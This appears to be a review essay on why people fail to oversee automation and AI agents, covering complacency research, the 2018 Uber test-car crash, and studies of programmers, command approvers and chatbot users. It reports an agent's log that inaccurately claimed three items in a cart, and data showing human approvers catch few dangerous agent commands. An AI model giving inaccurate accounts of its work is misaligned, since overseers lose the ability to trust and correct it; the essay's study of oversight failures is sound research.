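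*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied the objection to earlier data from a flight simulation with several tasks. It compared how participants had divided their attention with the most efficient way to divide it. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, but they became more efficient over time. Growing complacency should have made them less efficient, so the paper concludes that complacency does not fit this pattern.

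How to calculate the best strategy is also open to dispute. In the sampling model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, but in the formula above, a machine that fails a quarter as often needs half as many checks. Such differences come from assumptions about how much time and effort a check takes and how long a fault stays visible, and in most real jobs nobody has written these down. Moray and Inagaki's argument is most useful as a requirement that researchers record how often people check and state how often they should.

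The best rate of checking also depends on whose losses are counted. An operator who does all the work of checking and suffers none of the harm from an accident may be right, from her own point of view, never to check, while her employer or the public may be right to want a check every minute. Making her answerable for the result might change her behaviour, but giving her better information about the machine would not.

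### Making people accountable

In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether holding students accountable reduced automation bias. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than students who did not expect to justify anything. Being accountable for a different part of the job did not have the same benefit.

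Mosier, Skitka and Heers got a different result with professional pilots in 1998. They had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated flights in which they could make both kinds of error. Making some of the pilots accountable had no significant effect. But when the researchers reanalysed the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors.

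One likely reason for the difference is that pilots are already accountable. They can lose their licences and are responsible for their passengers' safety, so a researcher's request to explain themselves afterwards adds little. The students had almost no responsibility to begin with, so making them accountable could have a larger effect. The trial with doctors described earlier fits this explanation, since telling them that they bore full responsibility did not detectably change their accuracy.

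The pilots' sense of accountability is harder to interpret. The researchers looked for its relationship with checking after the fact and had not assigned anyone to feel accountable. Conscientious pilots may both check more and describe themselves as accountable, in which case making pilots feel more accountable would not make them check more. Pilots who had just caught an error may also have judged their sense of duty more favorably. Their reports call for particular caution because, when explaining their decisions, pilots in the same study tended to "remember" cues that had not been present.

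Skitka's students who had the aid showed a similar pattern. The more they agreed that it had let them off-load responsibility, the more omission errors (r = 0.44) and commission errors (r = 0.66) they made. They too answered after the flight, when they knew roughly how they had worked. The two studies suggest that felt responsibility helps explain automation bias even when no other person is present, but they do not show how an employer could produce it. The experiment with accountable students and the earlier one on individual feedback for pairs offer more practical guidance, because people in both checked better when they expected somebody to look at that specific part of their work.

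### Is complacency an explanation?

*Human factors and folk models* (Dekker and Hollnagel, 2004) argued that much talk of complacency is circular. For example, an inspector is said to have missed a crack because she was complacent, but the only evidence that she was complacent is that she missed the crack. The paper treats complacency as a folk model, meaning an everyday idea about the mind that has acquired a technical name without becoming more precise.

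Dekker and Hollnagel criticized folk models on three grounds, using complacency as their main example. They argued that these models replace one label with another, where a scientist would break a broad idea into measurable parts. They also argued that no result can refute folk models and that people easily apply them to situations they were never meant to cover. They wanted researchers to focus less on inferred states of mind and more on what people do.

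Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that cognitive engineering has well-founded concepts. They defended situation awareness (roughly, a person's grasp of what is going on), mental workload and trust in automation. They argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physiology and questionnaires, and can distinguish them from performance. If a questionnaire about trust predicts who will later miss a fault, then trust is distinct from the failure to notice it.

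Complacency, the main example in the original critique, is not among the three concepts the reply defends. Trust is the closest of the three, but evidence for trust is not automatically evidence for complacency. An inspector may trust a robot as much as it deserves and therefore rarely check it, or may distrust it and still not check it. The students in Skitka's study underrated their automated aid and still missed the events it failed to announce.

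A better defence of complacency comes from the experiments that measured checking. The first charge is fair when the only evidence of complacency is an error. It is much less fair when researchers have recorded which readings a person opened and compared them with a standard fixed in advance, as Bahner's group did. The charge that nothing can refute the idea also fails, because researchers used the sampling model to test complacency against data and rejected it. But these measurements only describe behaviour. They show that someone checked too little, but not whether she misjudged the machine, felt that the outcome was not her responsibility, or had other things to do. Parasuraman and Manzey's model is an attempt to explain the behaviour in terms of attention.

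In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) criticise the habit of treating people as unreliable components that training, procedures, design or automation must control. They argue that work as people do it always differs from work as designers imagine it, and that systems function because people adapt to fill the difference. One of their examples is a study of operating theatres, where staff went through an elaborate set-up before each heart operation because the new monitoring equipment did not show what they needed. They do not return to complacency or answer the 2008 reply.

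They recommend asking workers why it makes sense to work as they do. This question is useful when an operator seldom checks a machine. She may answer that her other instruments matter more, which is Moray and Inagaki's point, or that opening each reading takes four clicks and her manager counts how many cases she finishes. The question is less helpful when the reason is obvious and does not excuse the result.

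### The Uber test-vehicle crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A single operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the car. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the drive from the car's data and camera footage.

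The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her movement, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. It identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for a second without warning the operator. Uber had built in this delay because it worried about false alarms. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her.

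The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone, which she had put at the bottom of the centre console. She looked down about six seconds before the crash, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. She had spent 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads looking towards the bottom of the console.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. A rough calculation supports this. At 44 mph the car needed about 70 feet to stop with hard braking, and it would have travelled nearly 100 feet before braking if the operator took 1.5 seconds to react. To stop in time, the operator would have had to notice the woman about 2.6 seconds before impact, in the middle of the five seconds she spent looking down.

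Uber had used two people in each test car until less than five months before the crash, and its competitor Cruise also used two (Fortune, 2019). The NTSB found that a new tablet had made monitoring simpler, but that removing the second person gave the remaining operator more to do and eliminated a safeguard.

#### Time on watch, rare hazards and absent colleagues

The vigilance decrement explains the crash poorly, although a safety driver has much the same job as Mackworth's volunteers. The NTSB ruled out fatigue as a factor. The operator had placed her phone in the console before the drive began, and she was already inattentive on her first lap of the route, when she took her longest look away from the road, 26.5 seconds, more than 20 minutes before the crash. Her attention may still have worsened during the drive, since the NTSB does not report her glances minute by minute.

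The low-prevalence effect concerns people who are searching, and the operator was not searching for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The rarity of hazards could still explain why looking away felt safe. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's cars had driven it about 50,000 times.

Social loafing explains the crash even less well. She was alone in the car, and if people slacken when a colleague is present, losing her colleague should have made her more careful. One crash cannot test that prediction, since nobody compared her attention before and after the change. Social loafing might still apply if she thought of the car as a partner, but there is no evidence that she did.

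This was also not diffusion of responsibility in the strict sense, because the operator did not know of the problem until the last second, and then she acted. She may have felt in a looser sense that she could leave the road to the car, though the NTSB had no measure of how responsible she felt. If she did, she misunderstood the design, which relied on her in the emergencies where braking within the software's limits could not prevent a crash.

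#### What complacency and automation bias add

The NTSB itself described the problem as automation complacency. It named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause, called prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and listed Uber's failure to guard against complacency among the contributing causes.

This is an accurate description of her behaviour. Uber instructed operators to watch the road with their hands near the wheel and a foot above the brake, and the car was an experimental one that its makers expected to fail sometimes. Moray and Inagaki's objection does not excuse her. To watch the road, she only had to miss a television show, so even a tiny risk of a death made watching worthwhile. Looking away could seem the better choice only if she counted her own boredom and ignored the risk to pedestrians.

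Dekker and Hollnagel's first charge applies to complacency here, because the NTSB uses it to explain why the operator looked at her phone, and the evidence that she was complacent is that same look. She may have trusted the car after 73 uneventful laps, or she may equally have wanted to see the show and expected nobody to find out. Records of her phone use while driving ordinary cars would help to decide between these explanations, because if she had the same habit there, trust in automation could not explain it.

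Automation bias adds a more specific possibility, that she relied on the car's alerts instead of watching the road herself. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned her that it was switching itself off, and she took the wheel three seconds later. She then missed a problem that the system did not flag, which has the form of an omission error. One prompt response is weak evidence that she was relying on the alerts, but it shows that she had not stopped responding to the car altogether.

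This explanation also makes the car's alerts relevant. Volvo, which made the car, had fitted its own collision warning and automatic braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. In Volvo's simulations, the warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the automatic braking alone would have avoided hitting the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement. This does not excuse the operator, but Uber had put someone who was likely to depend on warnings in a car whose collision warning was switched off.

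#### What the second operator might have done

Skitka's two-person crews showed that a second person does not always help catch more. But a colleague in the passenger seat could have seen the driver's phone, and few people would watch television for a third of a drive with a co-worker beside them.

Uber already had a way to check whether the operator was watching the road, since a camera pointed at her throughout the drive, but the company rarely reviewed such recordings. She had never received a reprimand, and had won a performance award in the last quarter of 2017 for professionalism, collaboration and initiative. She was fully accountable on paper for watching the road, but nobody examined whether she did, and the experiments with students suggest that this kind of scrutiny changes how people check.

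After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in its test cars and began to monitor operators' attention in real time. It also changed the software at the same time, so its later safety record cannot show how much the second operator contributed.

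## Which concepts explain failures to oversee AI agents

Low effort and failing attention can explain some failures to oversee AI agents, but a supervisor may also be unable to judge the work at all. The safety driver in Tempe would have seen the woman with the bicycle if she had been watching the road. Someone who supervises an AI agent, however, can look at its mistake and find nothing wrong. She may be checking a program or an analysis that has many possible correct versions, and the agent has usually given a confident account of how it did the work.

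### What makes an agent's work hard to check

Older automation mostly did one defined job, such as holding a temperature or marking defects. An agent receives a goal and decides how to reach it, so a supervisor may have to check its method as well as its result. In *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a study for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh followed a biology laboratory that was testing agents on ordinary research tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It used a single fly to represent the group, when it should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, so the answer fell within the range the team had set as correct. The team discovered the shortcut only by going through the agent's steps.

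Wrong results can also look finished. Another task in the same laboratory was to label the moments when a fly's leg was on the ground. Some software numbers video frames from zero and some from one, and an agent that overlooks this when it moves data between programs will shift every label by a frame. The code still runs and the graph looks normal. The lead researcher's quick check for such graphs was whether the left and right legs alternated, as they do when a fly walks. This check would miss the error because the legs would still alternate.

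Agents explain what they have done, often at great length. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that had to find which two US presidents were born farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, about half an hour's reading. Shorter accounts can mislead. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use an agent that operates a web browser. One participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping cart and believed this, although the cart held only two.

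Finally, the supervisor may be less capable than the agent. The circuit-board inspector can see some cracks that the robot misses, but a programmer can now ask an agent for code that she could not have written and may not fully understand.

### Programmers who were confident and wrong

In the most detailed study of these failures, *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (October 2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its work without much checking. Many had done so deliberately, because the task was unimportant, they were in a hurry or the AI had been doing well. One called it a problem of discipline rather than awareness. Others realised how little they had checked only when something went wrong. Several described staying busy without evaluating anything, for example by repeatedly telling an agent to fix a problem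 until the program ran.

The researchers then gave 36 people six short programming tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, an agent wrote one correct program, one with a silent defect and one with a visible failure. Participants had to run automatic checks before handing in their code. These checks detected the visible failures, which a comment also pointed out, but not the silent defects. In the instructions, the researchers warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

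In one task, the program had to total a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds. A reviewer could catch this by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero, but not by rerunning the supplied example.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. The rate ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the refund task. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed a defect, they still rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.3 when they had fixed the defect and 4.1 when they had not.

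Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three senses of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully someone thinks she has checked. Behavioural oversight is what she visibly does, such as running tests or rereading the requirements. Effective oversight is whether she finds and fixes the defect. Participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases, so almost all the cases involved behavioural oversight.

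People's ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative than their confidence, but only when the researchers compared ratings from the same person. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. People who generally rated themselves higher did not check more than others. Even the within-person comparison overstates the value of self-reports a little, since someone who has just found a defect has good reason to feel thorough.

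Time on task was a better indicator. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. They also spent more of that time not typing (62% versus 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An employer who measured oversight by counting clicks and keystrokes could easily miss these differences.

The 43 failures happened at different stages:

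| What the participant did | Defects missed |
|---|---:|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, such as rerunning the example | 23 |
| Tested for a specific problem, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |

The first six cases look most like complacency. In the 14 cases in the last three rows, people had thought about what might be wrong and tested for it, so inability is a better explanation than low effort. Either could explain the 23 cases of general checking, since a programmer may rerun the example to avoid the effort of inventing a better test or because she can't think of one.

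Skill seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than people who rarely used them.

Other explanations fit less well. Participants had no human colleague to leave the work to. Some asked the agent to check its own code, but the study does not show whether they regarded it as a partner. A vigilance decrement would have made them worse over time, but they did better in the second round. Even complacency is hard to establish, since one participant said the tasks felt unimportant and did not deserve more effort, which was a reasonable view of a laboratory exercise.

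Professionals take similar shortcuts with real software. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* reports that some of the 17 experienced developers interviewed treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct. This saves a lot of reading, and the risk depends on what the tests cover.

### Whether seeing a failure makes people more careful

One interviewee said that finding an invented citation had "snapped me out of it". The experiment offers some support for this effect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. This could mean that people become alert after a failure and relax again after a single success.

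The evidence for that is weak. Only six people were in the group with a correct program in between. The counts also don't quite agree with the paper's overall figure of 40% for silent defects that followed a visible failure, which would be 14 of 35 rather than 13. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round, so if alertness merely wore off, their success should have fallen back to about that level. The explanation doesn't account for a drop to 9%, and chance may be responsible for much of it.

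The improvement between rounds is more promising. After the first round, participants saw which of their solutions had actually worked. They then fixed 51% of silent defects, compared with 28% before, while their confidence hardly changed. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but more of their checks addressed the requirements, and they more often recognised a defect when their tests revealed it.

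Learning about the errors may have made participants less complacent, but they had also practised on three tasks by then. Everyone saw their results, so there was no comparison group to show how much people would have improved without seeing them. One participant also began to suspect that the questions contained a trap, a reason for caution that is rare in ordinary work.

### Approving one command after another

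Data from actual use show how people supervise, though not how many errors they miss. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures for the shift from approving to interrupting mentioned earlier. New users of its coding agent let every action through automatically in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions behind them in over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%. (A turn is a stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

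Users may interrupt more often without catching more errors, because only 32% of interruptions were to supply missing technical context or corrections. Users also interrupted because the agent was too slow or because they already had what they needed. Across the company's wider service for software developers, people had some involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where the work was probably hardest to judge.

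Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users who approve actions individually accept 97% of requests to run a command or take a similar action, but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. The high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless. Measuring carelessness would require inserting commands that users should reject.

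Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid testers would reject a clearly dangerous command that replaced an ordinary one during each session. Only 143 (13.6%) did. The company published the result to justify replacing most manual approvals with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The testers also had none of their own files at risk. People protecting their own work might do better, but they would have to do far better for their approval to be a dependable safeguard.

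If the testers rejected harmless commands as often as ordinary users reject requests, about 3% of the time, their sensitivity (d′) would be about 0.8 and their criterion about 1.5. They would be poor at telling dangerous commands from safe ones and very reluctant to reject anything. The estimate is crude because users also reject requests for reasons other than danger.

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. A vigilance decrement could explain this drop, but so could the low-prevalence effect, as testers learned how rare dangerous commands were. Anthropic did not test whether a break restored detection. It also does not say whether the dangerous command was timed at random, so testers who faced it late may have differed from the others, for instance by clicking through requests faster.

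### When the supervisor cannot judge the work

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* argues that an effective supervisor needs four things: the power to change what happens, access to the relevant knowledge, control over her own conduct, and the right intentions. Loafing is a problem of effort or intentions. A supervisor who lacks the knowledge to judge the work may approve a bad result even when she is rested, conscientious and fully aware that the decision is hers. Training might supply that knowledge, or the system could give her better evidence.

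Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried to improve the evidence. They first watched 12 people work with the browser agent on several tasks. The person and the agent together got the wrong answer in 10 of 12 attempts at one task, which was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Another 12 people then tried three ways of summarising the agent's work. These participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary based on the task's requirements.

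The researchers used these results to design a new interface, which showed the requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with another 12 people. It helped them find errors faster (by about 0.65 standard deviations) but hardly changed their accuracy (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right (0.85). With so few participants, the study cannot rule out a useful gain in accuracy, but it suggests that clearer evidence can increase people's confidence more than their accuracy.

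People who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable, but the agent had carried out some step badly. In the fly experiment, by contrast, the answer was acceptable but the method was wrong. A supervisor who checks only the method or only the answer can miss one of these mistakes.

### Whether overseeing wears away the skill it needs

A supervisor who can judge an agent's work today may lose that ability later. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies Bainbridge's argument about fading skill to agents. It argues that a programmer who only reviews code gets worse at noticing its faults and depends more on the agent's explanations. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) makes the same point about laws such as the EU's AI Act, which assume a competent person will be there to take control.

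The first paper also describes a possible feedback loop but does not measure it. Companies often train AI systems on people's reactions. If tired or unskilled supervisors approve whatever reads well, training could favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which would make careful checking even harder.

The evidence for skill loss is also indirect. The paper cites research that links the use of AI to weaker critical thinking and declining professional skills, and an experiment in which people who wrote essays with a language model showed less connectivity between brain regions. Most of this research is about people who use AI to do a task, and none of it tracks how many of an agent's errors the same supervisors catch over months of work. One of Dissanayake's interviewees felt their coding skills were getting rusty. In the experiment on finding defects, frequent users of agents did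 no worse than other people, but this doesn't refute the argument because they may have been better programmers to start with.

The paper gives a good reason to expect that supervisors will find it harder to adapt to agents than to search engines, which some people cite as a precedent. A search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions, and someone has to follow its plan as it unfolds. This doesn't mean that adaptation will fail. The paper recommends that programmers do part of their work without AI. A direct test would randomly assign some programmers to do this and compare how many planted defects each group caught after six months. The paper also suggests treating missed planted errors as a sign that a supervisor needs a break or retraining, and making sure that the person who approves the work does not benefit from approving it.

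### Committing in advance to defer

In a talk, *Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that supervisors who are bad at judging an AI's work should sometimes stop trying to judge it. He says that people who make decisions with an AI's advice mistake difficult cases for easy ones, so they ignore the advice most when they would gain most from following it. He thinks that people who know their own limits should commit in advance to following the AI, just as Odysseus had himself tied to the mast because he knew he would not be able to resist the Sirens. If they don't make that commitment, other people may make it for them.

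An example from In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* helps show when this would make sense. An AI diagnoses 90% of patients correctly and doctors diagnose 80%. Suppose there are only two possible diagnoses and their mistakes are unrelated. Among 100 patients, the AI will be right and the doctor wrong for 18, and the doctor will be right and the AI wrong for eight. The doctor will get 80 patients right if she always overrules the AI when they disagree, and 90 if she never does. To do better than 90, she has to be more than 2.25 times as likely to overrule the AI when it is wrong as when it is right (18 divided by 8). She is unlikely to manage that if hard cases feel easy to her.

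People can also make the opposite mistake and trust advice that is wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions designed so that the AI's advice would be wrong. Participants with access to the AI almost stopped saying that they didn't know. They were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for mistakes helped only partly.

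In both arguments, people misjudge what they know. Whether they should defer to the AI depends on how accurate it is on the kind of case in front of them, which somebody has to keep measuring as the system changes. With agents, it also depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Anthropic now lets an automated check approve most actions by default, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

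Gaube and colleagues, who defend human oversight, acknowledge that people may sometimes be unable to oversee a system, but argue that approving individual outputs is only one layer of oversight. Other people can look for patterns across many decisions and have the system retrained, or enforce legal requirements. A radiologist who cannot tell that an AI has misread one brain scan might still learn from later diagnoses that the system has begun to miss more bleeds. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* also describes human oversight as necessary, but recommends that institutions build it into their structure instead of relying on reactive approval.

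Better design could also direct a supervisor's attention. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks for 82 exam answers, less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check everything, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They were happier concentrating on borderline answers and on the AI's known weaknesses. If Himmelreich is right, though, people should not rely on their own sense of which cases are difficult. It would be safer to choose cases using records of the AI's past errors.

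These proposals are reasonable, but a framework and a set of design workshops do not show that supervisors will catch more errors. Himmelreich's alternative also needs testing, particularly for agents, because his claim is about systems that only give advice.

### One change for each explanation

The explanations make different predictions about what would help, so a researcher can test each one by changing a single feature of the job and checking whether supervisors detect more of the agent's errors.

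| Explanation | Change that should improve detection | Has anyone tested it on people supervising AI agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Social loafing | Remove the second person who checks the work | Apparently not |
| Diffusion of responsibility | Name one person as responsible for acting | Apparently not. The trial with doctors concerned a language model's advice |
| Vigilance decrement | Give the supervisor a break | Apparently not. Anthropic found worse detection after many requests but tested no break |
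| Complacency | Show the supervisor errors the agent has made | Partly. Dissanayake and colleagues found an improvement after feedback, but had no control group |
| Inability to judge | Train the supervisor or give her better evidence | Better evidence, yes. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found no clear gain in accuracy. Training, apparently not |

A change can succeed for a reason other than the one listed in the table. Showing a programmer that the agent mishandled refunds may make her warier, but it also teaches her to test refunds. Researchers could separate these effects by later inserting both refund defects and other kinds of defects. She should get better at finding both if she had been complacent, but mainly refund defects if she had not known what to look for.

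A change can also address a real cause and still fail because another cause remains. If a programmer skims code she would not understand anyway, warning her about the agent will make her read more carefully without finding more defects, and training her will achieve little if she keeps skimming. Experimenters should therefore test some changes together, especially a warning with training, before ruling out either complacency or inability.

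Testing the five changes separately would take six groups. In the control group, supervisors would have a second reviewer, no named person in charge, no breaks, no information about past errors and only the agent's own summary as evidence. Each of the other groups would change one of these conditions. If the control group caught 40% of defects, about the rate for Dissanayake's programmers, and each person faced one defect, researchers would need about 173 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 55%. The total would be 1,038 people, slightly fewer than Anthropic has already tested, though testing combinations of changes would require more.

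## Whether AI oversight needs new terms

When a programmer approves a harmful command after a glance, researchers can call it automation complacency, automation bias or, since early 2026, cognitive surrender. The term they choose affects which earlier experiments they look up and which remedies they try first.

### Three positions on vocabulary

One argument for keeping the existing terms is that much simpler machines led to the same mistakes. The students in Skitka's study followed wrong instructions from a flight aid that could not hold a conversation, even though their instruments contradicted it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "automation bias" both for errors of this kind in aviation and for over-reliance on AI in medical diagnosis. Another argument is that researchers who study the same behaviour under a new name may overlook decades of research on remedies, such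 as holding people accountable for their accuracy or showing them a machine's errors during training, and have to repeat it.

A more cautious view is that researchers can keep the old terms if they qualify them. For example, they could drop "social" from "social loafing" when one person works with something she regards as a tool, and reserve "diffusion of responsibility" for cases in which the machine could have dealt with the problem itself. Qualified terms keep the link to earlier research while showing where the comparison with human groups is untested. Researchers have applied old terms to new settings before, as *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) does in studying automation bias in pathology.

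The case for new terms is that people can leave more of their judgment to a chatbot than to an autopilot. An autopilot does one job, and the pilot still decides whether the flight is going well. A chatbot answers almost any question, gives reasons and replies to objections, so a person can leave the judging to it as well. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, who proposed the term "cognitive surrender", argue that the usual division of thinking into intuition and deliberation belongs to a time when all thinking happened inside the human mind. Conversation itself also seems to have an effect: Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that talking with a language model persuaded people much more than a bare statement of the model's answer did. If AI changes how people reach conclusions,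 researchers who keep the old terms could mistake a new problem for a familiar one and choose remedies that don't fit it.

### What a new term has to do

A new term is worth having if it covers cases that the old terms do not, if researchers can measure what it describes separately from what the old terms describe, and if it leads to predictions that the old terms do not.

The low-prevalence effect differs from the vigilance decrement in three ways. It is present from the first minute of a session, researchers can vary it without making the session longer, and a break should not remove it.

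Poor naming causes two kinds of confusion. In a jingle error, which Edward Thorndike described in 1904, people assume that different things are the same because they share a name. In a jangle error, which Truman Kelley named in 1927, people assume that one thing is several because it has several names. Both were worried about psychological tests, where two questionnaires called "anxiety" may measure different things and questionnaires called "grit" and "conscientiousness" may measure much the same thing.

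"Cognitive offloading" is at risk of a jingle error, in which different things are treated as the same because they share a name. Shaw and Nave use the term for handing over a limited task, such as arithmetic, while continuing to think about the problem. *Development and validation of the AI cognitive offloading scale* uses it for delegating several kinds of mental work to AI, including reasoning and decision support. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes "inappropriate offloading of judgment to machines" as automation bias. A student who offloads a lot might be using a tool sensibly or might have stopped thinking, depending on the definition.

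"Cognitive surrender" may itself be part of a jangle, a set of different names for the same thing. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, use a nearly identical name for the harm they expect from AI that is too easy to use. Other writers use "epistemia" for accepting AI output because it sounds plausible, or "hollowed mind" for a mind that has come to depend on ready answers. These ideas may differ in emphasis, but their names suggest separate conditions, and establishing that would take evidence that a person can have one without the others.

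### Shaw and Nave's three experiments

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) define cognitive surrender as "adopting AI outputs with minimal scrutiny". They treat AI as a third system of thought, alongside fast intuition and slow deliberation, and argue that a person who surrenders lets AI replace both.

They tested this on 1,372 people with seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which every question has a tempting wrong answer. In the test's best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants could ask a chatbot, GPT-4o, for help. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short justification. Participants typed in their own answers and could ignore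 the chatbot.

The first experiment compared people with and without the chatbot. In the other two, everyone had the chatbot for all but one question. The second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per question. The third paid some people 20 cents for each correct answer, with a chance to win $20, and told them after each question whether they were right.

| Experiment | Correct without AI | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Wrong AI answers that people followed, if they had asked |
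|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 79.8% |
| 2, no time limit | 46.9% | 80.0% | 20.4% | 74.6% |
| 2, 30 seconds | 32.6% | 71.3% | 12.1% | 72.3% |
| 3, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 80.0% |
| 3, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 57.7% |

(For the second experiment, the two middle columns cover only people who used the chatbot at least twice, so they look more extreme than the others.)

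People consulted the chatbot on a little over half of the questions. In the first experiment, people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those without it, even though about half of its answers were wrong. Having more wrong answers did not significantly lower a person's confidence.

The share of wrong answers that people followed overstates the chatbot's influence. Some people who followed it would have made the same mistake alone, because its wrong answer was the one that people tend to think of anyway, and people without AI were wrong more than half the time. In the first experiment, the effect is still large after a rough correction for this. People who asked the chatbot and got a wrong answer were right at most 20% of the time. If they would otherwise have been right 46% of the time, like the people without AI, the chatbot led them to miss more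 than half of the questions they would have got right.

A better method is to have people answer first, then show them the AI's answer and count how often they switch from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes this as a way to measure automation bias. Shaw and Nave could not use this method because their participants answered each question only once.

People who got both payment and feedback rejected 42% of the wrong answers they received from the AI, compared with 20% for everyone else. But they were also much better at the questions without AI, so they may have rejected more wrong answers partly because they had solved more of the questions themselves. Their accuracy was 19 percentage points lower when the AI was wrong than on the question they answered alone, while the others' accuracy was 12 points lower. In both groups, this was a relative drop of just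 under 30%. The comparison is imprecise because each person answered only one question without AI, but it gives no sign that payment and feedback reduced the overall harm from wrong answers. The experiment also cannot separate the effect of payment from that of feedback.

The experiment also does not show that people were foolish to rely on the chatbot. In the first experiment, people who had it were right about 51% of the time, compared with 46% for those without it. Someone who copied every answer from a chatbot that was right half the time would have done slightly better than the average person working alone. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be sensible when the system is better than the person, so "surrender" is an odd word for it. As with complacency, one cannot say that people checked too little without knowing how much checking would have been worthwhile.

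### Whether "surrender" passes the tests

Shaw and Nave say that automation bias is about particular errors, while surrender is a broader habit of dependence in which people stop deliberating. This account of automation bias is too narrow, because people can show the bias even when the machine is right. An inspector who passes boards because they have no marks shows automation bias even when the boards are sound, but she makes an omission error only when a board is defective.

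The case most likely to need a new term is that of a person who no longer knows that she deferred to an AI. A pilot who obeys a warning light knows why he acted, but someone who has discussed a decision with a chatbot for ten minutes may later remember its reasoning as her own. Shaw and Nave suggest that this happens, but they did not test it. Researchers could test it by asking people a day later which answers they had worked out themselves.

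Surrender is also hard to measure separately from commission errors. Shaw and Nave counted it as surrender when people followed the chatbot's wrong answer, and researchers also measure commission errors by whether people follow a wrong recommendation. Across the three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot followed 73.2% of its wrong answers, rejected and corrected 19.7%, and rejected 7.1% but still got the question wrong.

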